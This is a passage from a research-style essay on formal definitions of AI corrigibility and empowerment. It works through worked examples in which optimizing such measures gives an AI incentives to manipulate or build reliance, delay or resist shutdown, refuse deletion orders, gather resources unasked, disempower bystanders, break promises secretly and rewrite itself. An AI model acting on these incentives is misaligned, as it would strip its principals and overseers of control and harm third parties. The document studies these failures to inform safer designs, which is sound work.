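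The essay considers several replacements. One counts the AI's influence as counsel if it moves the person toward what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good circumstances, and as manipulation if it moves them away from that conclusion. The author thinks this is worth considering, but isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

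Another proposal is for the AI to supply relevant information without aiming at any particular change in what people want. This fits common sense, and it would rule out the selective medical records. The author objects that an AI can't explain something new and counterintuitive unless it cares whether the listener ends up understanding, and that what people believe affects what they want. This is a real difficulty for teaching, though it seems less serious for much ordinary advice.

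One reader disagreed that manipulation might have no precise definition. The reader argued that a general intelligence probably works by dividing problems into smaller ones, and that it would fail if the part working on one subgoal kept overwriting the others. A capable mind must therefore contain some form of non-manipulation between its own parts. The reader admitted that this argument doesn't provide the definition.

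A reader of Harms's essay made the more practical suggestion of giving each instruction a budget of influence. A request such as "teach me about philosophy" implies an ordinary amount of influence on the principal's values. The AI would prefer typical ways of carrying out the request to ones that changed the principal unusually much or took unusual care to change nothing. If it wasn't sure how much influence was appropriate, it would ask.

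Harms thought the idea was promising but gave a counterexample in which a Propagandist gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. If a typical philosophy lesson would move the principal from 50/50 to 80/20 on some question, K is 0.19, and the AI could use the same 0.19 to instill the Propagandist's values and collect the resources. A budget therefore has to limit the kind of influence as well as the amount.

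The reader agreed, but wasn't sure that the AI should turn the Propagandist down without asking the principal. An insurance company might offer to pay the principal to stop smoking, and the principal might welcome both the money and the change. The reader suggested that the AI explain the benefits and harms and let the principal decide. This is sensible for insurance, but the AI would still be choosing how to explain the offer, so consent doesn't remove the problem of filtering.

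### AIs that earn approval by giving advice

AIs can learn to manipulate people even when their objective doesn't include a formula for power. In a 2025 experiment, Marcus Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to get good feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the problem. Using other language models to filter out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

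Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies a similar incentive mathematically. The AI in his model can only give advice. Reliance, written ε, is the fraction of the person's behavior that follows this advice, and the rest of the time they do what they would have done anyway. Some messages, such as flattering ones, increase reliance:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

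Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The AI's reward is the person's approval, which rises with reliance because people question an adviser's answers less when they defer to it. In each round, the AI can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance loses the AI 0.1 units of approval and closes 1% of the remaining gap to complete reliance. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round, reliance doesn't fade, and the AI discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per round. Starting from no reliance, one such message adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. After discounting, this gain totals 0.097 over a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 over a 16-round session. The AI's best policy is therefore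 to build no reliance in 15-round sessions but some in 16-round ones.

If the relationship has no end, the same numbers imply that the AI builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. In this example, the advice always favors an easy option over a harder task that the person values, so they neglect that task almost half the time. An AI trained on approval gains from this reliance, but an AI that maximized Harms's measure of power would count it as a loss, since following advice automatically a fraction ε of the time has the same effect as partly steering Alice's orders.

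The model also shows why checking messages one at a time fails. A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to do anyway, and so have no immediate effect on their behavior. A separate influence budget for each message would have the same weakness if it counted only immediate effects. Oberman proves that a firm cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and that wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of earlier advice, and both make the AI less useful. Wiping the memory also fails to limit reliance if people trust the AI heavily from the start of each session.

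These results are theorems about a simplified adviser, not measurements of real ones. The person in the model either follows the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to form a plan of their own. For example, if the AI tells a driver to turn left, the driver can't infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model also keeps the person's values fixed, and Oberman leaves changes in those values to future work.

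## When keeping options open blocks decisions

An AI can obstruct its principal's decisions without interfering with their judgment. Choosing one thing usually means giving up others, so an AI that maximizes the principal's options has a reason to delay or resist their choices.

### Three purchases

Suppose a person has enough money for a piano, a boat or a motorcycle, and an AI places their orders. Before they choose, they can get any of the three, so their channel-capacity empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. After they buy the piano, they have no money left and nothing to choose, so their empowerment is 0.

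Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, falls in the same way. The person is certain to have a piano and can't get the other two things, so the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The score would also be 0 if the AI had bought a piano without asking. Neither measure reflects whether the person got what they wanted.

The AI can gain by delaying orders, but not by refusing them outright. Both measures depend on what would happen if the person placed an order, and if the AI never carried orders out, the person couldn't get any of the three things. If it instead holds every order for a fixed 30-day cooling-off period, during which the person can still change it, channel capacity over 30 one-day steps is 1.6 bits on every day of the wait.

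Individual power does discount delay, but only slowly. If γ is 0.99 per day and ζ is 2, a person with *k* days left to wait has

log₂(3 × 0.99^(2*k*)) bits

This is 1.56 bits with one day left, and it stays above 0 for waits of up to 54 days. An AI that added up the person's power over a year would impose a 54-day wait, because each of those days scores higher than a day after the purchase. If "still has the money" also counts as a possible goal, the score before the purchase never falls to 0, so a longer wait always adds a little more.

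The same incentive can be useful. If the shop offers full refunds and an exchange takes two days, the person still has 1.55 bits after buying the piano, so the AI has a reason to look for a shop with good refund terms. The incentive causes problems with decisions that can't be undone, including those that people make because they can't be undone.

### Equal weight for every moment

Harms's formula gives credit for carrying out a choice, and in a single round this is enough to make the AI shut down on request. To cover many rounds, he gave the principal separate values and actions at each time step. He kept a single domain for all of them, because people can care about the future and the past as well as the present. The simplest score is then an average over all *T* steps:

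(1/*T*) × Σ gain_t × sim_t

Here gain_t is the empowerment gain for the principal at time *t*, and sim_t is the similarity factor for their values at that time.

This average gives the AI a reason to refuse to shut down. Suppose the AI could run for ten days, and each day it is available gives that day's principal 100 points of power. On the first day there is a probability *p* that the principal will order a permanent shutdown. If the AI's policy is to obey, the first principal has 100 points of power over whether it shuts down, and each of the other nine has an expected 100 × (1 − *p*). If its policy is to ignore the order, the first principal has no such power and the other nine have 100 points each. Obeying gives the higher average only if *p* is below 1/9, or about 11%. If the AI could run for 1,000 days, *p* would have to be below about 0.1%.

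The AI may also refuse to spend money or materials, because the principal might want them later. Evidence about what the principal will want makes no difference, because the formula draws the principal's later values at random from Q. Even if everyone knew that the principal would be content without the AI for the rest of their life, the AI would still count being shut down as a loss to each of their future selves.

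Equal weights also make early orders hard to revoke. In Harms's example, the principal's first order is to make paperclips, and the best way to empower the person who gave it is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. The AI will always be inclined to do this, however often the principal says they have changed their mind. Harms wasn't sure this was entirely bad, since an order to make the world good would also persist if the principal later developed a brain tumor.

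A small example shows why the average doesn't favor the latest order. Suppose an AI will build either a library or a swimming pool, and the principal gives one order on each of three days. Each order is equally likely to be for either building, regardless of the others. The principal rates the building they want at 100 and the other at −100.

| Which order the AI follows | Power on day 1 | Power on day 2 | Power on day 3 | Average |
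|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| The latest | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| The majority | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the AI follows the majority of the principal's orders from three days, one day's order decides the result only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The AI therefore does best by treating the principal's past and present orders as votes.

The essay *why should corrigible agents favor the present* shows how badly such a vote can go. A principal tells an agent to buy apples on 364 days in a row. The next day, the price of apples soars, so the principal asks for oranges. The principal would have to repeat this order 364 times before oranges had a majority.

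Other approaches also have trouble when there is more than one round. According to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an optimal agent using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is corrigible under certain assumptions, including that the game is played only once, but small changes to those assumptions can make it incorrigible.

### Being present

Harms concluded that he had taken a wrong step, and proposed giving most of the weight to the present. But a policy covers every situation the AI might meet, so it doesn't contain a "now". Harms's solution is to make the AI work out the time from clocks, memories and whatever else it can observe. If it can't tell Monday from Tuesday, it has to act in the same way on both. The score then weights each moment by the probability that the AI is in it:

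Σ P(now is *t*) × gain_t × sim_t

Harms calls this being present. In the ten-day example, suppose the AI is 98% sure that it is the first day and the principal is almost certain to order a shutdown. Obeying now scores about 98 and refusing about 2, so the AI obeys. It would obey whenever it was more than 50% sure of the day. It would also buy the oranges.

An AI that served only its present principal would be useless. As *why should corrigible agents favor the present* points out, a command takes time to reach the agent, so such an agent would never follow one. It could assume that the principal still wants what they ordered a minute ago, but then it would be acting on its own guess about their wishes. The essay instead bases the priority of later commands on the principal's ability to correct the agent. The agent may respond with some delay, but when two commands conflict, it must eventually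 follow the later one. The essay leaves open how long the delay can be, though a 54-day wait that is only annoying for a piano could be disastrous for a shutdown.

Serving only the present principal also makes long projects harder. Today's principal may want a bridge in ten years, and because the domain includes the future, the AI has a reason to start building. But next year the AI will serve next year's principal, so it can't count on its own cooperation later. It therefore has less reason to begin work that will be worthless unless finished, and it may have a reason to rewrite itself to serve today's principal for ever. One reader of Harms's essay doubted that developers could easily train a competitive AI whose ultimate preferences were all short-term.

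The other drawback affects the future principal. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 98% chance that today is Monday and a 2% chance that it is Tuesday. An action that reduces Tuesday's score from 100 to 0 lowers its expected score by only 2 points, so it would take that action for any gain above 2.04 points on Monday. For example, it might help the principal run up debts that leave them with few choices the next day. Harms suggested spreading some weight over nearby moments, which he hoped might also make the AI check with its principal before acting. He called that hope wishful thinking and didn't work out how wide the spread should be.

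### A long-term total that penalizes powerless moments

Heitzig and Potham also combine power over time, but in a way that makes it costly to leave somebody powerless at any moment. For one person, with the parameter for inequality between people set to 1, their long-term aggregate is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^*u* × 2^(−η × I_h(s_*u*)))^ρ]

Here *u* counts the steps from now, γ_r discounts later steps, and I_h is individual power. If η (eta) is 1, a moment with 0 bits of power adds 1 to the sum before discounting, a moment with 1 bit adds 1/2, and a moment with 2 bits adds 1/4. The sum therefore measures powerlessness, and L rises as the sum falls. Without discounting, two moments with 1 bit each add up to 1, while one moment with 0 bits and another with 2 add up to 1.25, so the AI prefers the even split. A larger ρ (rho) gives more weight to possible futures in which the person has little power.

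Every extra moment lowers L because it adds a term to the sum. So a future that ends early scores higher than the same future continued, even if the person would have had plenty of power in the extra time. To avoid rewarding an early end, the sum has to continue after it, at 0 bits per step.

The aggregate doesn't remove the incentive to delay. In the piano example, if η and ρ are 1 and γ_r is also 0.99 per day, the best waiting period is 46 days. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* argues that the AI will eventually obey, because otherwise the person couldn't attain their goal. This is right, but the delay may be long. The paper's numerical example, in which the AI asks for one confirmation, sets γ_r to 0. The AI then ignores the person's power at later steps, so the example leaves out most of the AI's incentive to prolong the choice.

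The 2026 paper's argument for binding promises is incomplete too. In its model, a commitment removes the forbidden actions from the AI's later choices, so the argument explains why the AI would make a promise but not why it would keep one it could break. After the 46 days, for example, the AI could deliver the piano or announce another 46-day wait. If the person believed the new promise as readily as the first, breaking the old one would raise L by about 0.25 bits.

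Heitzig and Potham's AI takes higher-scoring actions more often, but it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. With the setting from their 2025 experiment, and only these two actions to choose from, it would break its promise about 70% of the time. The main protection is that people would stop trusting it, which may reduce their power later, and the AI's model of human behavior can include this response. This is a good reason to keep promises that people can check within a long relationship, but a much weaker reason to keep a final promise or one that the AI can break secretly.

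The AI would avoid an irreversible change only if the change removed goals that the measure counts. Learning to read is more or less irreversible, but it gives people more options, so the AI would encourage it. If nobody has included preserving an old forest in the set of goals, felling it would not lower the measure.

### Decisions that people want to be final

Some commitments give people more options than they remove. Suppose a student can choose between two jobs now, or sign a loan contract, train, and then choose among eight. The contract takes part of their salary, but if we ignore the delay, it raises their choice of jobs from 1 bit to 3. An AI that maximized individual power would probably help them sign. But a promise to keep a friend's secret removes the option of telling it and may add no others. The person's measured power then falls, although the promise would be worthless if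 they could easily take it back.

Self-restraint is an even harder case for this measure. Suppose a gambler asks an AI to block their access to a casino. Without the block, they can always gamble if they want to, but when they want to stay at home they succeed only 60% of the time. With ζ at 2, their power is log₂(1² + 0.6²) = 0.44 bits. With the block, they always stay at home and have 0 bits. The block lowers the score however weak their self-control is, because it removes the 1 that gambling contributes to the sum, and staying at home can never contribute more than 1.

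The calculation changes if the AI expects the person to lose their savings, and with them many later options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* predicts that the AI would withhold the means of self-harm unless it thought the person probably wouldn't use them. The AI might refuse the block to somebody who asked for it and impose it on somebody who didn't, because it would act on its own prediction rather than the person's decision.

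Harms's formula doesn't settle the matter either. If the gambler says on Monday, "Don't let me book anything on Friday", the formula's average weights the gambler's Monday and Friday selves equally. An AI that favors the present will serve the Friday self and make the booking. *why should corrigible agents favor the present* leaves open whether a command can bind an agent to ignore later ones.

A safer solution is to put the restriction outside the AI. On Monday the gambler could have the AI add them to the casino's exclusion list. The casino would then turn them away on Friday even if the AI did everything they asked, and people could still correct the AI. This doesn't work for every promise, but it avoids teaching an AI that some orders entitle it to ignore its principal from then on.

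Deleting a dangerous AI system is another decision that people may want to be final. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask whether US law would let people switch off future AI systems that had legal rights. They find that such rights might make permanent deletion problematic. But they also find that, in almost every case that matters for safety, the law would let people suspend a system reversibly by storing its state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They think suspension could be enough for safety.

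A measure of options also favors suspension, because the principal keeps the option to restart a stored system. But the principal may want to remove that option, for example because thieves could steal the copy or a later government could misuse it.

Suppose the principal has 4 bits of power if the AI keeps the copy and 3 bits if it deletes it, but an escape would leave them with 0 bits permanently. If η and ρ are 1 and γ_r is 0.99 per year, deletion gives the higher L once the chance of an escape is above about 1 in 1,400 per year. That threshold seems reasonably cautious. But the AI uses its own estimate of the danger, so if the AI puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the principal puts it at 1 in 100, the AI has a reason to disobey an order to delete the copy.

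### If the principal dies

When a principal dies, nobody is left to give the AI later orders. In 2024 Harms favored having the AI leave a note and shut down, even if the principal had only been missing for a long time without explanation. If the principal had appointed a successor, the AI should answer to that person, and if the principal had told it to destroy itself on their death, it should do that.

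In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (November 22, 2026), Harms no longer thinks shutting down is the most corrigible response. His best guess now is that the AI should stop acting on the outside world but keep observing and thinking. If it is wrong about the death, people can correct it more easily while it is still listening.

Harms wrote the essay after a debate with somebody whose position was close to his old one. They had been discussing an AI that, when first switched on, believes a mistake has left an important part of corrigibility undefined. Harms thinks the two cases are analogous because in both the AI has no clear way to proceed.

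The formulas give different answers when the principal has died. If the formula weights every moment equally, the principal's past selves still count, so the AI would go on serving them and nobody could release it from their orders. If the formula counts only the present, an AI that was certain of the death would give every action the same score. But if it thought there was a 1% chance that the principal was alive, listening for their orders might score 0.01 × 100 = 1 point, while permanent shutdown would score 0.

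That supports Harms's new answer over his old one, but the same calculation rewards much more than listening. The AI could raise its score by searching for the principal, protecting its own power supply or stopping the principal's family from switching it off. If designers want it to stay passive, they need a separate rule. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate scores every action the same if the dead person was the only one it covered, since nothing the AI does changes that person's power. If it also covered other people, the AI would keep empowering them.

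There is still a good case for shutting down. People can check that a machine is off more easily than that it is only listening, and an AI that is off can't be fooled by somebody pretending to be the principal. If the AI stores its state first, the principal or a lawful successor can restart it. Staying passive has a clear advantage mainly when nobody entitled to restart the AI can physically reach it, for example when the principal is lost at sea with only a radio.

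## Gathering resources for the principal, and the people who lose by it

An AI that maximizes its principal's options has a reason to add new ones as well as preserve the old. Money, energy and computing power add options of almost every kind, which leads to a simple argument:

1. With more resources, a principal can attain more goals, or attain the same goals more reliably.
2. The measure of power rises when either of these happens.
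3. The AI can gather resources for the principal.
4. An AI that maximizes the measure takes whichever action raises it most, whether or not anybody asked for that action.
5. So unless something else raises the measure more, the AI gathers resources unasked.

Gathering resources for the principal can raise the power score even if the principal doesn't want them. Suppose a retired gardener who wants no more money can afford any of 20 goals, which gives 4.3 bits of individual power. If the AI made enough money to put 20,000 goals within reach, the score would still rise to 14.3 bits.

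If options grow in proportion to money, each doubling of the gardener's wealth adds one bit, so the incentive to add more weakens but never disappears. The incentive might not weaken at all if power rises linearly with money, which Heitzig and Potham think is plausible because one can pay other people to make independent choices in one's favor.

The AI may also end up with more power than the person it serves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives the example of an AI that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the AI can understand and use. The paper calls it debatable whether this is a problem if human power also rises. It can be a problem for corrigibility, because a principal may be unable to correct an AI much more powerful than they are.

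### What the power-seeking theorems add

Turner and colleagues had made a related argument in 2021 about an AI's own power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their definition. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and γ discounts later rewards.

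Turner and colleagues' theorems compare goals by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose one action leads permanently to state A, while another leads to a choice between B and C. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. A has the highest reward in two of them, and B or C has it in the other four, so keeping the choice open is better under most of the shuffled goals. These models often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is better under most goals. The researchers conjectured that farsighted agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

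Thorstad raises three objections. First, the theorems concern keeping options open, and it takes a further argument to show that an agent would seize enough resources to disempower humanity. Second, most people find money useful but don't rob banks, because they value other things as well. Third, we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards, because it pursues the goals it has and might never have had the shuffled ones.

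The remaining objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as ones where the agent counts different sheep, and the agent can never leave the network. By the same theorems, most goals now favor entering Dreamland. If agents would really enter it, the danger has an easy fix. If they would stay out because its states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor way to predict their behavior.

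Much of this criticism is weaker when the AI's goal is its principal's power. The designers have written in a goal that favors power, so nobody has to guess whether training will produce one. An AI with no other goal also lacks the values that keep people from robbing banks. Dreamland becomes a counterexample to the measure itself, because an AI that measured power by counting reachable states would have a reason to send its principal there.

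Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. The same reasoning applies to a principal, who has more options when other people have things to sell and skills to offer. This gives the AI a reason to keep other people productive, but not necessarily to keep them free.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general account, in which an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent that maximizes expected utility and cares at all which outcome occurs will want any resource that widens that range in every direction. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to being such resources, though he concedes that this description idealizes them quite a bit.

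He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one situation might let a person rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let the person make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Somebody who would be happy with nine of the ten prefers the first situation, where a good outcome is certain instead of 92% likely. Somebody who would be happy with only one prefers the second, where the chance of getting it is 25% instead of 11%.

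Individual power ranks these situations anyway, but the ranking depends on the list of goals. With ζ at 2, tripling scores higher than ruling out if each goal is to get a particular outcome (−0.7 bits against −3.0), but lower if each goal is to avoid one (3.1 bits against 3.3). An all-purpose resource raises the score on either list, however, so this theorem does little to weaken the argument about resources.

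Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. In a world of many competing agents, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things people want, such as a quiet private life. An AI of modest ability might therefore leave the gardener alone, because a failed scheme could end in court. A much more capable AI would have less to fear from failure.

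### Four attempts to remove the incentive

The designers could make the AI's goal count only narrow correctability. If a principal can already install any policy they can think of, another million dollars doesn't raise Turner's measure of narrow correctability. But the principal also needs time, health and safety to correct an AI, and money helps provide them.

Potham and Harms say that a corrigible AI would acquire resources "only as directed by and for the principal", but one of their own examples fits this only loosely. An agent notices that concern for poor people is distracting its principal from correcting it. It decides against stealing, trading stocks or selling services, because these could have unintended consequences, and instead spends its free time on research and designs that could make the principal rich. It tells the principal about this at the next natural opportunity. They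 classify this agent as corrigible, but not one that buys groceries unasked so that hunger won't make its principal worse at correcting it. Both agents reason from resources to correction, and the main difference is how far they act in the outside world without permission. Counting the policies a principal can install doesn't measure that difference. The narrow target therefore weakens the incentive to gather resources and redirects it toward whatever keeps the principal able to make corrections.

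It also gives outsiders little protection. In other examples that Potham and Harms accept as corrigible, one agent sets up a camera to photograph strangers without their consent, and another kills a burglar on its principal's orders after warning that the killing can't be undone.

A cap on the score would remove the reward for unlimited options, but not for extra security. Suppose the score is capped at 10 bits and the principal already has 10, with a 1% chance of losing everything in a crash. The expected score is 9.9 bits. If a larger reserve cuts the risk to 0.1%, that rises to 9.99, so the AI builds the reserve. It would then insure against ever less likely disasters.

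Subtracting the principal's power under the null policy, as Harms's formula does, doesn't change which policy scores highest. A floor works better, because it requires the AI to keep the principal's power from falling below the baseline but doesn't reward raising it further. Such an AI still needs another goal to be useful, however, and resources help with most goals. The incentive to gather resources then comes from that goal rather than from the measure, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues apply in their original form, as do the objections to them.

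Finally, the AI could ask before gathering resources. Potham and Harms would let their agent suggest a trip to the grocery store. Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't produce this rule by itself, because it only gives the AI a reason to confirm orders, and here the principal hasn't given one. If designers add the rule, the AI still gains from a "yes", so it has a reason to present its plans attractively. Unlike the other three attempts, asking returns the decision to the principal. But many principals will accept a fortune if offered one, and the AI doesn't ask the people who would lose by it.

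### The bystander

Power sometimes comes at nobody's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the order. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies this conflict in simulated rooms of 25 squares, with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, and whenever one of them arrives, their goal moves. An assistant that can move the boxes learns to help the user, and its training doesn't account for how the bystander fares.

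The paper's version of empowerment resembles channel capacity over a few steps, but it uses the person's actual pattern of behavior instead of the most informative one. Bystander disempowerment is then

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

where J_B is the bystander's expected empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. If the total is 30 bits with the reference assistant and 24 with the trained one, the bystander has lost 6 bits. The reference in the experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

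A theorem in the paper gives a sufficient condition for this loss. Suppose the trained assistant makes 20 more trades that help the user and hurt the bystander than the reference assistant does, and the bystander loses at least 0.1 bits in each. If the trained assistant's other actions give back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander is at least 0.5 bits worse off. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses, so the experiments have to show how often such trades occur.

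They used 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. One version of each assistant increased the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The assistant disempowered the bystander in these shares of the layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
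| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the assistants that could move any box. For the last row, the paper suggests that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so freezing gains less. The 27% figure may therefore be low partly because of this modeling choice, as well as because of the merits of empowerment as a goal.

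The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that couldn't pull boxes back stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the user was near. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

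Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the baseline. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it in place counts as disempowerment. Compared with the null policy, an assistant that does nothing, the trained assistant would have taken nothing away. The rates in the table could look quite different against that baseline. The layouts also weren't a neutral sample, since the program that generated them placed the user where boxes could trap them.

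The experiments' estimate of empowerment also has a gap. The program tries each of a person's possible moves and then simulates everyone, including the assistant, moving at random. It therefore detects a blocked corridor but misses an assistant's habit of stepping into the bystander's path.

The paper tests one remedy, maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. The objective gives the two people equal weight, which the paper describes as hard to justify. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each could take.

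### Counting everybody

A plain sum can also favor sacrificing one person to give another slightly more. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* therefore combines people's individual power in a way that penalizes inequality:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h)

The sum runs over all the people, and ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ at 1, somebody with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, somebody with 4 bits adds 1/16, and somebody with 8 bits adds 1/256. As before, P rises as the sum falls:

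| Power of two people, in bits | Plain total | P |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 6 and 2 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 8 and 0 | 8 | about 0 |
| 20 and 4 | 24 | 4.0 |

If an AI had eight units of money to share out and each unit bought one bit of power, it would divide them equally. The last row shows a soft cap, because P can't exceed the second person's 4 bits however powerful the first person becomes. With only one person and ξ at 1, P equals that person's power, so the cap disappears and the full incentive to gather resources returns.

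The formula follows from axioms like those for individual power. Under these axioms, everyone counts equally, adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. In the earlier version, Heitzig and Potham give examples of the tradeoff between people. If two people each have many options, taking one from the first must be offset by giving at least two to the second, or at least five if the second started with twice as many as the first.

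They chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last binary choice. Taking someone from 1 bit to 0 adds 1/2 to the sum, and no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can fully make up for it. But gains to several people can. If each of 145 other people went from 1 bit to 1.01, their combined gains would outweigh the loss. By the paper's theorem, protecting the last bit against any gains to *k* people who start with 1 bit requires 2^ξ − 1 to be at least *k*, so a billion people would require a ξ of about 30.

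Changes in population size cause another problem. Every person adds something to the sum, so removing anyone raises P. With three people at 4, 4 and 0 bits, P is −0.2, and removing the third raises it to 3. The dead therefore have to stay in the sum at 0 bits, or the AI would have a reason to let the least powerful die. Births also lower P. If a child with 2 bits joins two adults with 4 bits each, P falls from 3 to 1.4. The paper predicts difficulties with population ethics in very large settings, but these examples involve only three people.

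The aggregate is still a clear improvement for bystanders. An AI that maximizes it has a strong reason not to trap them in corners, and is less willing to give anybody the means to harm others. But the principal becomes one person among many. If the principal has 10 bits and a neighbor has 3, giving the neighbor another bit reduces the sum 128 times as much as giving it to the principal. The AI would even take power from the principal to give it to the neighbor. The paper lists redistribution between people among the possible side effects, and says this isn't clearly undesirable when it raises aggregate power.

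The more people the AI serves, the less reason it also has to let any one of them turn it off. Suppose each person has 5 bits while the AI runs and 4 bits if it shuts down. A working off-switch gives the principal one extra bit now, but pressing it leaves everyone worse off at the next moment. With both moments weighted equally and η and ρ at 1, an AI that served only the principal would leave the switch working as long as the chance of a press was below one half. If the AI also served 999 other people, the chance would have to be below 1 in 2,000.

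An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes a compromise in which the AI assists its current principal but may not let aggregate power decline in the long run. Individuals can still lose power, because the limit applies only to the aggregate. If two people have 4 bits of power each, the AI could permanently reduce one to 3.5 bits if it raised the other to 4.8. A separate floor for each person would prevent that, but then a small loss to any stranger could block a useful project.

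Potham and Harms instead let the principal be a group whose members decide who belongs to it. In one example, the principal tells the agent to answer to a friend named Harry as well. The agent warns that this will leave it less able to empower the original principal, then obeys. When two members disagree about mass-producing a drug, the agent takes the less drastic course and doesn't produce it. It also refuses to remove a member without consensus. These rules keep the AI answerable to identifiable people, but they protect outsiders only if the members choose to protect them.

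## Agents that can modify themselves or build successors

If an AI has rules about whom it answers to, those rules protect people only while it keeps them. A capable AI might edit its own code, train a replacement or hand its work to another program, so a high corrigibility score for the original agent may not apply to the program that runs afterward.

Delegation is the simplest case. Suppose an AI runs a factory and people can install any of four policies in it, so its narrow correctability is 2 bits on Turner's measure. The AI then writes a second program that accepts no instructions and hands the factory over to it. People can still install any of the four policies in the first AI, so its score is still 2 bits even though it no longer runs anything. Attainable utility would fall, but only if it is calculated over a long enough period to include what the second program does.

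### Serving the principal of 6 November

An agent might also keep its goal of corrigibility but lock in which version of its principal it serves. Harms proposed giving most of the weight to the present principal, so that old orders wouldn't outweigh new ones. On 6 November, such an agent cares about being corrigible to the principal of 6 November, but it can foresee that the next day it will care about the principal of 7 November instead. Agents generally have a reason to protect their goals, so it seems that this one should rewrite itself overnight to keep serving the 6 November principal and ignore the 7 November one.

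A reader of Harms's essay raised this objection, and Harms gave two answers. He based the first on his verbal definition of corrigibility. A corrigible agent that noticed the problem would tell the principal that its future self might not answer to the principal's present self, and ask whether this was a flaw they wanted to fix. If the principal already knew, the agent would leave the arrangement alone, since the principal could change it at any time.

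His second answer came from the formula. If only 6 November counts, then everything afterwards, including the agent's own later goals, is part of the world that the principal's action can affect. The agent therefore does what that action shows the principal wants. It rewrites itself if they want it to obey their 6 November self over all their later selves, but not if they want to be able to change their mind.

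Most orders don't settle this. Harms conceded that there is a problem if more or less the only possible principals who would say "make paperclips" are those who value nothing else. Suppose these single-minded principals rate a permanent commitment to paperclips at 100, ordinary ones rate it at −100, and both rate an agent that stays open to new orders at 50. If a fraction *q* of the possible principals who would give the order are single-minded, the commitment is worth 200*q* − 100 on average. This exceeds 50 when *q* is above 75%, so the agent then makes the commitment.

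Harms's weights make this likely because his distribution Q favors simple values, and wanting as many paperclips as possible is much simpler than wanting some paperclips and a pleasant life. This could put *q* very close to 1. A principal could avoid the problem by saying "make paperclips until I tell you to stop", which a paperclip fanatic would never say, but they would have to think of this before giving the first order.

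### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020; first released in 2019) accounts for self-modification from the start by placing the agent's reward function inside the world, where the agent or anyone else might change it. It then adds a safety layer based on utility indifference, which makes a shutdown worth as much to the agent as continuing to run.

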